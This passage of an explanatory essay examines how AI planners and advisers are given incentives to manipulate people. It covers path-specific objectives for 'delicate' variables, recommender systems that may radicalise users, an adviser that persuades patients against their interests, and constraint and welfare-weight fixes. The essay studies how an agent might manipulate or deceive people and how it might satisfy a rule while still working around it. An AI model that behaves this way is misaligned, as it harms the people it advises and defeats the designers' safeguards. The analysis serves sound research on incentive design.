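| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Leaflet | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Telephone calls | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Leaflet that also makes half of everybody feel guilty | 0.8 | 0.6 |

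An adviser that maximises uptake sends the leaflet that makes people feel guilty as well as informing them. Under the path-specific score, the telephone calls are no better than doing nothing, and adding guilt to the information does not raise the score.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and an ordinary agent barges them into a river to get past. If the person's position is delicate, the agent scores the short way as though the person were still blocking it, and takes the long way.

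An agent with a path-specific objective has no reason either to change people's opinions or to preserve them. This differs from penalising an agent for changing things, because an agent rewarded for keeping opinions constant would have a reason to stop people from changing their minds on their own.

The planner still needs a good model of people, because it has to estimate what they would have thought or felt under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a default policy that the designer trusts, assuming a rule for how the variable changes by itself, or freezing the variable at its present value. Experiments alone can't measure the path-specific score, except for effects within a single step, because a real person can't respond to both the plan and the default. The calculation therefore needs a simulation or further assumptions.

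### Indifference is not protection

In the ice cream example, suppose the agent sometimes acts at random and accidentally knocks the person into the river. The agent then takes the short way because the path is clear. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. But the agent would have no reason to warn the person about a slippery bank or to help them out of the water.

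The same objection applies to the two leaflets in the table. A path-specific objective removes the planner's reason to manipulate people but gives it no reason to avoid manipulating them. The leaflets have equal scores, so the planner will send the one that causes guilt if it is a penny cheaper to print.

Whether this is safe depends on whether the delicate variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays closed even when used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. But they also point out that the content a user finds most interesting might happen to radicalise them. In that case, a system designed only to show interesting content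 would radicalise people without having any incentive to do so.

Their second experiment shows this problem in a simulated recommendation system, where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time, but it only slowed the drift in those preferences. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

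The method also works poorly for the adviser. Suppose the patient's belief that the treatment suits them is delicate, and the default is honest advice. Under the default, only the 30% whom the treatment suits would believe that it does, so the score is 0.3 for every value of *q*, and the adviser has no incentive either to mislead patients or to be honest. If the default is to give no advice, every patient declines, and all policies score 0. The designer has to choose the default and also give the adviser a reason to be honest.

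### Constraints and weights

An explicit constraint rules out certain plans however well they score. In the ice cream example, either a ban on barging or a penalty of 11 for it would be enough. A ban on recommending the treatment to people it doesn't suit would make the adviser honest. Such rules work when the designer can specify in advance what is wrong, which is often impossible for delicate variables. A constraint on outcomes can also cover accidental harm, which a path-specific objective ignores, but the planner still has an incentive to find a way round it.

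The law also constrains the prosecutor by requiring a full report. The prosecutor complies, but the judge still convicts 3/7 of innocent defendants, because the rule covers what the prosecutor reports and not how the prosecutor investigates. A rule that patients must know the adviser's policy and remain free to decline has the same weakness, since *q* = 3/7 satisfies it.

Mishra and colleagues describe constraints on outcomes, such as a minimum expected payoff for one agent. If patients must gain at least 2 on average, the adviser chooses *q* = 1/7, which gives an uptake of 0.4 and an average gain of exactly 2. A planner that maximises something else will usually give people only the minimum, so the designer should set it at a level that would be acceptable as the actual result.

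Another approach is to make the planner care about the people it affects. If the adviser gives weight *w* to each patient's gain, its score for *q* up to 3/7 is

$$0.3 + 0.7q + w(3 - 7q).$$

Each unit increase in *q* adds 0.7 to the score through higher uptake and subtracts 7*w*, so the adviser is honest if *w* is above 0.1 and sets *q* to 3/7 if it is below. A small weight is enough here because an unsuitable treatment harms the patient by ten times the adviser's gain from it.

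An agent that cares about other agents' payoffs can be exploited when those agents respond to its behaviour. Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded their shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the new equilibrium, the shaper cooperated and the opponent defected, because a player who cares equally about both payoffs has no reason to punish exploitation.

Giving weight to patients' payoffs also doesn't protect their choices. Suppose orderlies forcibly treat exactly the people whom the treatment suits. The patients gain 3 on average, as they do under honest advice, so an adviser that cares only about uptake and patients' gains has no reason to prefer asking them. The designer could also give weight to patients' *options*, for instance by rewarding the adviser for every patient who could have prevented the treatment by declining. Forced treatment would then earn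 less reward. But patients have the same two options at *q* = 3/7 as they do under honest advice, so this weight wouldn't discourage the adviser's persuasion. Mishra and colleagues favour changing people's circumstances over dictating their policies, because people can then still make their own rational choices, but the patients whom the adviser persuades also make their own rational choices and gain nothing from them.

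To protect patients from both force and persuasion, the adviser's objective therefore needs at least two separate terms, one for what the patients gain and another for whether they can refuse. Modelling the patients more accurately does not add either term.

### Prediction and value are separate decisions

How to predict people and how to value their choices are separate decisions, and the adviser can combine them in any way. Suppose all patients know the adviser's policy. If it values only uptake and uses a fixed-policy model, it recommends the treatment to everyone, and they all decline. With a responsive model, it chooses *q* = 3/7 and gets twice the uptake that honest advice would. The patients' average gain is 0 in both cases.

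Now suppose the adviser gives patients' gains a weight of 0.2. It chooses honest advice under either model, and patients gain 3 on average. The fixed-policy model still mispredicts what would happen if the adviser recommended the treatment to everybody, but an adviser with this objective doesn't choose to do that.

People who mean well can still do harm if they rely on a poor model. In the causal game of the home insurance market, a ban meant to help customers leaves them worse off, and a regulator would need a model in which other agents respond to the ban to foresee this.
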